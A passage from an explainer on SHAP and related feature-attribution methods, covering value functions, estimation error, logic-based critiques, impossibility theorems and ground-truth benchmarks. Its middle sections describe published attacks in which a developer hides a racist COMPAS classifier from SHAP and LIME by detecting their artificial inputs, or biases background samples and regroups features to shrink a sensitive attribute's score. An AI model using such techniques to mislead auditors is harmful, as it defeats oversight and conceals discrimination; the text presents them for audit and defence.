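| A, B and C | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The model's predictions haven't changed, but B's score has fallen by more than half, and the combined score of B and C is lower than B's was alone. If B were a sensitive attribute and C a harmless-looking proxy, two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same model just because one had included C.

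If we know that B causes C, we can avoid this by counting only the orders in which B joins before C. *Asymmetric Shapley values* does this by giving up symmetry. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead splits a feature's total effect on the prediction into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features. Both methods need causal knowledge that users may not have, and Kumar and colleagues consider their sensitivity to it a significant limitation.

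Some of their objections apply to any value function. Take f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so x gets a score of 2. The function is at its maximum there, but a person who wanted a higher output might take the positive score as a reason to raise x. A Shapley value compares the present output with an average, so it doesn't show how changing x would affect the output.

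They also object that when a model multiplies independent features with zero averages, the features all get equal scores, even when their values differ. This seems less serious, since equal credit is as reasonable here as it was for x₁x₂x₃.

### Choosing by purpose

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that each version is right for some purposes. Marginal values are "true to the model" because they credit only features the model uses, while conditional values are "true to the data" because they account for correlations between features.

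Their example for marginal values is a bank's loan model, a logistic regression they trained to predict defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by their scores and replaced up to ten of them with the average value, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This had to happen, because in a logistic regression a feature's marginal score is exactly the change in the log odds from setting that feature to its average. The example is still fair, since applicants want to know what would change this model's decision.

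Conditional values did better in a test by Chen and colleagues, who used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They fitted a Lasso model, a type of linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values spread the credit across each group, so ranking genes by them put more of the 40 near the top than ranking by marginal values did.

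But they found that an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights across correlated features, did about as well with marginal scores. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours. A researcher who wants to learn about the world may therefore do better to change the model than the explanation. Neither approach guarantees that high-scoring features are causes, since a model can also rely on suppressor variables, which only help it cancel noise.

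Marginal values are the better default for judging whether scores are faithful to a model, because conditional scores can't distinguish f = x₁ from g = x₂. When the features are strongly correlated, we should check how many of the marginal samples are realistic before trusting the result. Conditional values are better for finding proxies. When Chen and colleagues explained a mortality model that didn't use body mass index, body mass index still got a conditional score because it correlates with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. They suggest using conditional scores to detect models that depend indirectly on an excluded attribute, but acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis could do the same.

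Researchers still disagree about how to replace a missing feature. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses only conditional values, on the grounds that the other two versions overemphasise a model's algebraic form. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice controversial. Létoffé and colleagues reject the usual expected-value payoffs altogether and propose a payoff based on logic.

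### What the software computes

A user who runs "SHAP" may get any of several quantities:

| Tool | How it fills in missing features | Scores for the copied feature |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | Marginal | (0.5, 0) |
| TreeSHAP, interventional mode | Marginal | (0.5, 0) |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent mode | Proportions stored in the tree | (0.5, 0) |
| SHAP's linear explainer | Marginal or conditional | Either |
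| shapr | Conditional | (0.25, 0.25) |

*shapr* (2025) describes a package for R and Python that estimates conditional values, and calls Kernel SHAP's approximation misleading when features are highly dependent.

TreeSHAP, a fast method for models built from decision trees, is the most confusing case. In path-dependent mode, it follows the correct branch wherever a tree splits on a known feature. Where a tree splits on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the number of training examples that took it. Kumar and colleagues class this as a conditional method, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) calls it observational.

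These labels are misleading. A tree that computes f = x₁ has no split on x₂, so knowing x₂ can't affect which branch the method follows, and x₂ gets a score of zero, whereas true conditional values would give it 0.25. In the drug-use experiment, Frye and colleagues found that TreeSHAP's scores roughly followed the marginal ones, with extra credit for the most predictive feature because trees tend to split on it first. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi that the method assumes the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree", which may differ from the real one.

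### Errors from sampling

The scores also contain estimation error, because Kernel SHAP samples the groups of features and fills in missing values from a limited set of background rows. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) report in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* that some of the SHAP library's explainers used a random sample of 100 rows whenever the background dataset was larger.

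In the copied-feature example, the marginal score for x₁ is 1 minus the share of ones among the background rows. With 100 random rows, this share has a standard error of 0.05, so the score would fall between about 0.4 and 0.6 in 95% of runs. That variation could change the ranking of two features with similar scores. Using 400 rows would halve the error, and repeating the calculation with new rows shows how much the scores vary. But more sampling would not turn the marginal scores (0.5, 0) into the conditional scores (0.25, 0.25), so the choice of value function matters even when the estimates are exact.

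Conditional values are harder to estimate. The obvious method is to average the model's output over the real cases that match the known features, but with precise measurements there may be no other case that matches. The first feature added to the known set then determines the output completely and gets all the credit. Each feature comes first equally often across all the possible orders, so every feature gets the same average score, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to give sex and body mass index identical scores. Accepting near matches helps, but the scores then depend on how near a match has to be.

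Other methods fit a statistical model to the features. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) compares many of them. An error in the statistical model can change the scores even if the model being explained stays the same. Chen and colleagues found in simulations that the estimates took longer to settle as the correlation between features rose, so conditional values are hardest to estimate when they differ most from marginal ones.

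### Hiding a racist classifier

Because marginal sampling produces unrealistic inputs, a dishonest developer can build a model that behaves differently on them. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, did this with three parts:

1. A biased classifier, which makes its predictions from a sensitive attribute alone.
2. An innocuous classifier, which uses only features unrelated to that attribute.
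3. A detector, which estimates whether an input is a real record or an artificial one made by the explanation method.

The combined model uses the biased classifier for real records and the innocuous one for artificial inputs. To train the detector for SHAP, the researchers took real records, replaced random subsets of their features with background values, and trained a random forest to distinguish the altered records from the originals.

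They tested the attack on the COMPAS dataset, which contains the criminal histories, demographic details and risk scores of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The biased classifier labelled defendants high-risk if they were African-American and low-risk otherwise. The innocuous classifier used one or two made-up decoy features. The first two rows below show how often the attack removed race from first place in the explanation, and the last shows how often the combined model agreed with the biased classifier on real records:

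| COMPAS test records | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Race not ranked first, one decoy | 100% | 84% |
| Race not ranked first, two decoys | Nearly 100% | 67% |
| Same prediction as the biased classifier | 100% | 91% |

SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. Slack and colleagues attribute this to local accuracy, which makes SHAP distribute the whole difference in output and so tends to spread credit over several features. Another likely reason is that many of SHAP's artificial inputs keep nearly all the original values, so the detector misclassifies them as real records. On a dataset about crime in US communities, the attack with one decoy displaced race for every test record. But the combined model agreed with the biased classifier only 75% of the time, so a developer would have had to give up a good deal of the intended discrimination to hide the rest.

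The attack didn't require knowing SHAP's exact settings. The researchers trained the detector on a background of 10 cluster centres, and the attack worked equally well when the explanation used 5 or 15 centres. A background of all zeros made the attack more effective, presumably because it made the artificial inputs easier to recognise.

The SHAP scores were accurate in a sense, since the combined model did use the decoys on the inputs that SHAP gave it. But they were useless to the auditor because those inputs were nothing like the defendants. Conditional values are a natural defence. If every artificial input looks like a real record, the detector can't tell them apart, and the model gives its biased predictions on both. But this works only as well as the estimate of the conditional distribution, and race would share its credit with any correlated features. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another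 defence for both SHAP and LIME.

A simpler check is to compare the classifier's predictions for African-American and other defendants. This would expose the bias, because the attack changes the explanation but leaves most real predictions biased.

### Choosing the background data

Laberge and colleagues consider an auditor who has already made that comparison and found that a model favours men. The company replies that the gap comes from legitimate features that differ between men and women. To check, the auditor uses SHAP to divide the gap among the features, with women as the inputs to explain and men as the background. For privacy reasons, the company supplies only a sample of each group.

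The company can cheat without changing the model. The score for sex is an average over the background rows, so the company can calculate what each man in its data would contribute and give more weight to those who make the score small. But the auditor has the model's outputs for the full dataset and can test statistically whether the sample's outputs look like a random draw. The company therefore minimises the score for sex plus a penalty for making the sample's distribution of outputs differ from the full dataset's, then keeps only weightings that the tests rarely detect.

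This manipulation reduced the size of a sensitive feature's score by up to 90%. On one income dataset, gender went from having the most negative score to ranking sixth. An auditor could also reproduce the misleading result with the standard SHAP library, which would make it look trustworthy.

The attack works only on models in which the effect of sex depends on other features, as it can in most neural networks and tree-based models. If a model added a fixed bonus for men, sex would get the same score against every man in the background, and the company would gain nothing by choosing among them. The best defence is for the auditor to draw the background rows. Statistical tests are weaker protection, since the company can design its sample to pass them.

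### Changing how a feature is recorded

Even routine data preparation can change the scores. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, studied models that predict income from US census data. For one person, age was the most important feature, with a score of 0.99. The researchers then divided age into 12 equal ranges and replaced each person's age with the median of their range. With the same model and explainer, the score fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth.

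For example, suppose a linear model adds 0.02 to its output for each year of age, and the average age is 45. A 30-year-old gets a marginal score of 0.02 × (30 − 45) = −0.3. If the explainer receives 40 instead, because that is the median of the range "under 50", the score becomes −0.1. Both scores are correct for the age entered, but the second explains a decision about a 40-year-old.

Hwang and colleagues also searched for the age ranges that would make age look least important. The scores had to match the original prediction at least as often as they did with equal ranges. In the income data, they matched for 88.6% of people with two ranges and 94.6% with seven. The researchers could also hide the importance of race in a model of public health insurance. Putting White and Black people into one category brought it close to zero, while 98% of the explanations still matched the original predictions.

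Their most dramatic result, a shift of up to 20 places in the ranking of age, comes from a different experiment, in which they trained a new model on the grouped ages. A model trained on less precise ages may depend on age less, so part of that shift could reflect a real difference between the models. The results with a fixed model are better evidence that SHAP's scores can mislead.

They recommend that audits cover data preparation as well as the model. An auditor should run SHAP on the exact values the model receives in use, and ask for the original records to check that nobody has regrouped them for the explanation.

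## Can SHAP scores mislead about which features matter?

Even exact SHAP scores computed from accurate data can mislead an auditor about which features matter. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) construct models in which the only feature that matters for a prediction gets a score of zero, while a feature that makes no difference gets a larger one. They attribute the problem to the value function Lundberg and Lee chose, the expected output when only some features are known, rather than to Shapley's formula itself.

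### A decisive feature with a score of zero

Marques-Silva and colleagues use logic to define which features matter. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if no smaller set within it is sufficient. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Suppose a bank approves everyone who has a high income or a guarantor, and no one else. If an applicant has both, either one guarantees approval, so both are relevant, while the applicant's age is irrelevant.

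Their simplest counterexample is a decision tree with two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal chance. The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is −0.5 if x₂ = 0 and 1.5 if x₂ = 1. At the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output of 1, and changing x₂ does nothing, so x₁ is the only relevant feature. SHAP's payoffs are:

| Known features | Possible outputs | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
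| None | −0.5, 1.5, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1.5, 1 | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

x₁ raises the payoff from 0.75 to 1 if it joins first and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if it joins after x₂, so its contributions of 0.25 and −0.25 average to zero. x₂ adds 0.5 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its score is 0.25. The marginal and conditional versions agree here because the features are independent.

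The zero for x₁ comes from cancellation, as it did for (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1). The gap between the two scores can be made as large as we like. If we replace the outputs −0.5 and 1.5 with −599 and 201, x₁ still gets zero and x₂ gets 100. The cancellation doesn't have to be exact. Changing −0.5 to −0.4 gives scores of about −0.01 and 0.24, which are just as misleading. Whether a fixed baseline helps depends on the baseline. The baseline (0, 0) gives (0.5, 1), which still ranks x₂ first, while (0, 1) gives (−0.5, 0), which correctly assigns a nonzero score only to x₁.

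Létoffé and colleagues also describe a continuous function with limited steepness, since a tree with three possible outputs may seem artificial. When x₁ = 1, the function's output is 1 for every value of x₂. Yet at (1, 1), SHAP again gives x₁ a score of zero and x₂ a positive score.

### What a score of zero means

These scores are correct by SHAP's definition. They add up to 0.25, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 0.75. Someone who knew neither feature and then learned that x₂ = 1 would be right to expect a higher output. SHAP measures a feature's average effect over the input space, which can be zero even when the feature guarantees the prediction.

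People often read a score of zero as "no influence". Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of relative survival. Those rules may have had no effect, but the tree shows that this doesn't follow from the scores.

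Some researchers who use SHAP defend it by pointing to its success. One defence, quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, acknowledges the criticism but cites discoveries in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigour, and they want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of the many papers that rely on SHAP. That request seems too broad. Papers that used SHAP to measure average effects don't need correcting, but researchers who dismissed a feature because of its low score should check what happens when that feature changes.

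### Corrected scores and their cost

Marques-Silva and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but change the value function. The payoff v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature tree, the payoff is 1 for every group that contains x₁ and 0 for the others, so the scores are (1, 0). In another of their trees, only x₁ and x₂ of the four features are relevant. The usual SHAP scores are (0, 0, −0.042, −0.208), and the corrected ones are (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). In general, a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The method also works when the outputs are categories such as "cat" and "dog", which have no meaningful average.

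The corrected scores are never negative and always add up to 1, so they no longer show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. For max(0, x₁ − x₂) at (3, 1), neither feature alone guarantees the output of 2, so each gets 0.5, even though x₂ lowers the output. For numerical outputs, the scores also depend on how large a change counts as a different prediction. For 100x₁ + 0.001x₂, with both features between 0 and 1, each feature gets 0.5 if any change counts. If changes below 0.01 don't count, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0.

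Work on databases supports part of the criticism of SHAP. In *Shapley Revisited*, Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) study how much each record contributes to a query's answer. They argue that the meaning of Shapley's axioms depends on how one turns a problem into a game, so the uniqueness theorem can't justify any particular value function. They also suggest that a different definition could fix some problems with what SHAP scores mean, though it would take more computation. But they criticise payoffs of 0 and 1 in their own field, because averages of "true" and "false" are hard to interpret. The corrected SHAP scores also use these payoffs, so they probably have the same problem.

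Létoffé and colleagues state that there is no known polynomial-time algorithm for computing the corrected scores exactly, meaning one whose running time stays manageable as the number of features grows. Their tool, nuSHAP, estimates the scores by adding features in many random orders and recording which feature makes the set sufficient. Checking sufficiency is fast for some models, including decision trees, but not for complex ones. For those, nuSHAP checks only a sample of inputs and treats a set as sufficient if every sampled input with the same values for those features has the same prediction as the input being explained. With n sampled inputs and m features, each check takes at most about m × n steps. A poor sample can make a set look sufficient when it isn't, so the guarantee applies only to the sampled inputs.

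### How often the conflict arises in trained models

The critics chose the numbers in their trees to produce misleading scores, so the trees show that the problem is possible but not that it is common. They also compared SHAP with nuSHAP on trained models, ranging from logistic regression to a convolutional network, using ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits. Both methods used the same sampled inputs. For each prediction, the critics measured how well the two methods' five highest-scored features agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives the most weight to the top places.

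The average agreement was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers, about 0.7 on a small logic puzzle, about 0.2 on positions from the game Connect Four, and 0.00 on the digits. On the digits, nuSHAP was faster, taking 49 seconds per explanation against 281 for SHAP. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two tools. This is too strong for the small datasets, although even random rankings of the four iris features would overlap a good deal. The two definitions often lead to different rankings in practice, but these results can't show that SHAP is at fault, because the comparison takes nuSHAP's definition of importance as the standard.

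A more direct check is to change the features that SHAP scores near zero. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) did this in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, using models that predict Californian house prices and red wine quality. For 33% of these features on the housing data and 28% on the wine data, the change shifted the prediction or the explanation by more than a set tolerance. LIME's figures were slightly lower, at 30% and 26%, so the problem isn't peculiar to SHAP. These results suggest that a low score is a poor reason to ignore a feature, but they don't give the exact share of wrongly dismissed features because they include shifts in explanations as well as predictions.

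### Can a score predict the effect of a small change?

People often want to know how a small change in a feature would affect a model's output. A rejected loan applicant may ask whether a longer credit history would help, and a hospital may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't guarantee better answers to such questions than guessing.

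They treat the applicant's question as a hypothesis test. One hypothesis is that raising the feature raises the output, and the alternative is that it lowers the output. The applicant sees only the attribution scores for the present input and uses some rule to choose between the hypotheses. The rule's *specificity* is the probability that it accepts the first hypothesis when that hypothesis is true, and its *sensitivity* is the probability that it accepts the alternative when the alternative is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models the applicant might face. The theorem states that for every possible rule

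specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin (0.5 + 0.5) and always answering "raise it" (1 + 0) both total 1, so no rule based on the SHAP scores can beat guessing.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Completeness has its usual meaning, while linearity here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

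- *The baseline reaches beyond the neighbourhood in question.* One training example with a clearly different value of the feature is enough when the baseline is the training data.
- *The models are flexible.* They can behave in any of the ways under test near the input and follow a different straight-line path farther away. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this, but linear models can't.

We can see why the theorem holds from functions of a single feature. Completeness then fixes the score as the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The table compares three functions at x = 1, with a baseline of 0:

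| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Slope at 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(4x, 3 − 2x) | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| max(x, 5 − 9x) | 5 | 1 | 1 | −4 |

For a model with one feature, the SHAP score is the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, so it doesn't determine the slope at the input. With an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, the functions x and min(4x, 3 − 2x) both score 1, but raising x slightly increases the first and decreases the second. Functions that are identical around the input can also get different scores. For example, x and max(x, 5 − 9x) are equal for every x above 0.5, but their scores are 1 and −4. The same examples work in models with many features because SHAP is linear, so adding separate functions of the other features doesn't change this feature's score.

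The plain gradient is better for this purpose. It distinguishes x from min(4x, 3 − 2x), and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always detect whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. That guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, as the flat part of 1 − max(0, 1 − x) showed.

Bad cases could still be rare under a worst-case theorem, so Bilodeau and colleagues also analyse simple functions of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For n = 2 and x = 1, with baseline values that average 0 and whose squares average 0.75, the score is 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. They have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time.

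### Tests on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tables (wines, credit applications, chess positions, proteins and shellfish) and three were small images. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They used the scores to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

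SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than random on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to random on images. The image result is weak evidence about ordinary heatmaps, because the tests covered single pixels, while people usually look at whole regions.

SHAP failed partly because the researchers took a higher score as evidence that raising the feature would raise the output. But in a linear model, the marginal SHAP score has the opposite sign to the weight whenever the feature is below its average. If the weight is 2, the average is 0 and the feature is −1, the score is 2 × (−1) = −2, although raising the feature raises the output. A reader who knew the average could divide the score by −1, the feature minus its average, to recover the weight. The theorem covers rules that make such corrections,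 but the experiments didn't use them.

This may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum than when it was zero, which was each feature's average after rescaling. No feature can be below its minimum, so with that baseline, a positive score in a linear model always means the feature's weight is positive.

Other evidence is more favourable to SHAP. Spieker and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the size of a feature's SHAP score and the effect of shifting that feature. It was 0.63 on the housing data and 0.29 on the wine data, compared with about zero for random scores. LIME did slightly better, at 0.71 and 0.31. The models were built from decision trees, not neural networks, and the test ignored the direction of the effect. SHAP can therefore be informative about how sensitive some trained models are to each feature,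 even though no theorem guarantees it.

### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run SHAP can also change the feature and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple version of this test, which tries n random values of one feature within a distance δ of its present value and reports an effect if the output changes. If the feature has no effect, the test never reports one. If the output changes by at least ε somewhere in the range, and the model's slope never exceeds L, the test detects the effect with probability

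1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs of the model give a probability of 92%. A steeper model, with L = 100, needs about 575 runs to reach 90%, because an effect can be confined to a narrower range of values.

The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of effects of this size, again with L = 1. Their SHAP estimates for the tables took more, about 50,000 runs for each explanation, because they combined 100 background samples with 500 groups of features.

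The theorem is therefore mainly a reason to state the question before choosing a method. It doesn't show that SHAP scores are random or that they fail to divide the difference from a baseline among the features. It also concerns a reader who has the scores for only one input. Recomputing the table's scores at x = 1.1 would give 1.1 for x and 0.8 for min(4x, 3 − 2x), which would reveal that the slopes have opposite signs. But with one feature and a baseline output of zero, the scores are the model's outputs, so we could learn the same thing by querying the model directly.

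### Does the theorem apply to LRP?

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the standard versions of LRP. In a ReLU network with biases, basic LRP is equivalent to gradient × input, which isn't complete. At x = 1, it would give the function x a score of 1 and min(4x, 3 − 2x) a score of −2, so it distinguishes the two functions that SHAP can't. Without biases, basic LRP is complete for a baseline of zero, but such networks aren't flexible enough for the theorem to apply, because doubling every input always doubles the output.

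The α1β0 rule also falls outside the theorem, since it violates linearity, but it can fail in the same way. At (3, 1), the one-neuron networks max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, ⅔x₁) both output 2 and both get α1β0 scores of (2, 0). Raising x₂ lowers the output of the first network but doesn't affect the second, so you can't tell from these scores whether x₂ matters.

### Equally good models that rank features differently

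All the problems so far arise within a single model. A further one appears when we train the same kind of model again, because two models with the same accuracy can rely on different features. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. In May 2026, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking of features by importance can have all three of these properties:

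- *Faithful*: whenever a model gives one feature a higher attribution than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model.
- *Complete*: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.

The attributions here describe a feature's overall importance, such as its average absolute SHAP score across a dataset.

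The theorem's premise is that for any two features in a correlated group, some good model ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. A complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other, say x₁ above x₂. A stable ranking keeps that order for every model. But one of the models relies more on x₂, so a ranking faithful to that model must put x₂ above x₁, which is a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues also checked the four-line proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

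The simplest case is the earlier pair of functions, f = x₁ and g = x₂, where x₂ always equals x₁. No single ranking of the two features fits the marginal SHAP scores of both functions. Conditional SHAP scores avoid this contradiction only because they are equal for the two features, so the ranking they give is not complete.

The result follows almost directly from the premise, because if two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, one fixed ranking can't match both. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is simple, and they stress that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values. If a retrained model really does use different features, a faithful explanation *should* change. Instability is mainly a problem for people who want to learn about the data, or about a type of model in general, from one trained model.

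How often retraining changes the ranking of two features depends on how evenly matched they are. If they are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each ranks higher in half of the retrained models. If one is usually more important, reversals are rarer, even when the features are correlated. When the average gap between their attributions equals one standard deviation of that gap across retrained models, about 16% of models reverse the order.

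How unevenly a model uses correlated features also depends on the type of model. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Whichever correlated feature the model picks first captures most of the shared signal, leaving less for the others. For a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues' basic formula, 1 / (1 − ρ²), predicts that the model will use the favoured feature about 5.3 times as often as the others. In their simulations, the ratio was only 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep, so the formula predicted the direction of the effect but overstated its size. The imbalance is most extreme in Lasso, which often uses only one feature from a correlated group. In random forests, which train their trees independently, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

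Estimates of how common the problem is depend on what researchers count. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Spieker and colleagues looked at individual predictions instead. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for house prices and 27 for wine. For a given input, SHAP ranked different features first in only 10% to 12% of pairs of models. These results are compatible because two models can agree on the top feature and still disagree about the order of two closely matched features lower in the ranking.

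Spieker and colleagues also checked whether such disagreements reflected real differences between the models. If they did, each model should respond more strongly to the feature that SHAP ranked first for it. The models did not do so in 76% of the disagreements on the housing data and 66% on the wine data, close to the result for random scores. The researchers suggest that many of the differences come from the explanation method and not the models. The mismatches may also arise because SHAP compares a feature with its average while the test shifts it by a fixed amount, so the two can differ even when the scores are exact.

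### Averaging over many models

To remedy this, Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, which trains several models with different random seeds and averages their SHAP importances. Interchangeable features then get nearly equal averages, and the researchers report a tie when the difference is not statistically significant. Averaging over M models reduces the variance to 1/M of a single model's.

In simulations with correlated features, two features swapped order in 16% to 19% of comparisons between single models, but in only 3% to 4% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. Resampling the data used to explain one model didn't help, because the instability came from training rather than errors in estimating the scores.

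Close pairs need many more models. To keep the chance of a reversal below 5%, the number must be at least

M ≥ 2.71 · σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the average gap between the two features' importances and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models. For two measurements of tumour size in a breast cancer dataset, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so a reliable order takes about 120 models.

The result also depends on which models go into the average. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, note that many of the best decision trees for a dataset can compute the same function, which distorts measures of feature importance across the set. If three trees compute x₁ in different ways and one computes x₂, a simple average gives x₁ three times the importance of x₂.

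SHAP scores averaged over models may also be wrong about the model in use. Averaging the marginal scores of f = x₁ and g = x₂ gives (0.25, 0.25), the same as the conditional scores. If a bank uses f, half of the total score goes to x₂, which f ignores. The average describes what models trained on this data tend to use, but a rejected applicant needs to know what this model did. Caraker and colleagues recommend that people who have to explain one particular model report its own SHAP scores next to the average, with a warning about which rankings could change after retraining.

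## What do tests with a known right answer show?

Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for an ordinary trained network, but researchers can set up cases in which they know, or nearly know, which features matter. They can generate images in which only one object answers a question, add a marker that a network must rely on, or choose a network's weights by hand. They then compare the attribution scores with the known answer. The test is only as reliable as that answer, which in most cases describes the task or the data instead of the network.

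### Questions about a single object

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* uses computer-generated scenes of three to ten coloured objects on a grey surface. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the right explanation is the set of pixels that show that sphere. The network answered 98.2% of the benchmark's 39,761 single-object questions correctly.

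Mass accuracy is the share of the relevance that falls on the right object. Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scored pixels that lie on that object, where K is the number of pixels it covers.

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, best setting | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| α1β0 LRP in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
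| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The researchers did not test SHAP. LRP can't have reached 0.85 just by finding objects that stand out from the background, because a map with its relevance spread evenly over six equally large objects would score about 0.17.

When the key included every object in the scene, Integrated Gradients scored 0.97 and LRP 0.96. Most of the relevance that Integrated Gradients put outside the target object was therefore on other objects. This may not be a mistake, because the network has to rule out the other objects to find the tiny cyan sphere, and it works by comparing pairs of image positions. The researchers checked their key with questions about colour, since only the object shows its colour. The scores hardly changed (0.87 for LRP and 0.70 for Integrated Gradients), which supports the key, though the network still has to pick out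 the right object in these questions.

The researchers chose each method's settings by their scores on these same questions, and the settings mattered a lot. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with an average colour as its baseline but only 0.27 with black. LRP did best with the α1β0 rule in all the hidden layers and a special rule for the input, and did very poorly with the ε rule in every layer. Sixt and Landgraf found that the winning rule's maps hardly depend on which answer we explain, but this weakness can't lower its score on this benchmark.

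### Mosaics of photographs

A similar test uses mosaics of real photographs. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) arranged four ImageNet photographs in a square, two from the class to be explained and two from other classes. They assume that evidence for a class comes mainly from photographs of that class, so positive scores should fall on the two target photographs and negative scores on the others.

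Suppose an explanation of "cat" puts relevance of +6 and −1 on the cats, and +2 and −3 on two cars. Its *precision*, the share of positive relevance that falls on the cats, is 6/8, or 0.75. Its *specificity*, the share of the relevance on the cars that is negative, is 3/5, or 0.6. Random scores would get about 0.5 on both.

Fresz and colleagues tested attribution methods on 10,000 mosaics from all the ImageNet classes and recommend LRP and Kernel SHAP over the others. LRP was best on VGG11, while SHAP was more consistent on ResNet-50. But no method did well on every measure. The highest average specificity on ResNet-50 was below 0.6, so the methods were poor at showing which parts of an image counted against a class.

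A low score can also result from the network's mistakes. Precision fell sharply when the researchers replaced cats and sports cars with two similar breeds of mountain dog, which the network may confuse. If it treats a Greater Swiss Mountain Dog as evidence for "Bernese Mountain Dog", a faithful map should highlight both. Fresz and colleagues describe a stricter design by Rao and colleagues, which avoids this problem by giving the network a separate output for each photograph in the mosaic. Each output then depends only on its own photograph, so any relevance assigned to the others is certainly wrong. Even so, a map can score well by putting all its relevance on a single pixel of the right photograph.

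### Removing parts from artificial birds

The right answer can also come from the network's own behaviour. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generated 50 species of artificial bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They rendered each test image again without one of these parts and recorded how much the network's score for the species fell. A good explanation should rank the parts by how much the score fell when each was removed.

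This is a deletion test, but it avoids the usual problem of unnatural images. The training data included many birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak resembles images the network was trained on. Removing a part also leaves no black patch, because the computer draws whatever lies behind it.

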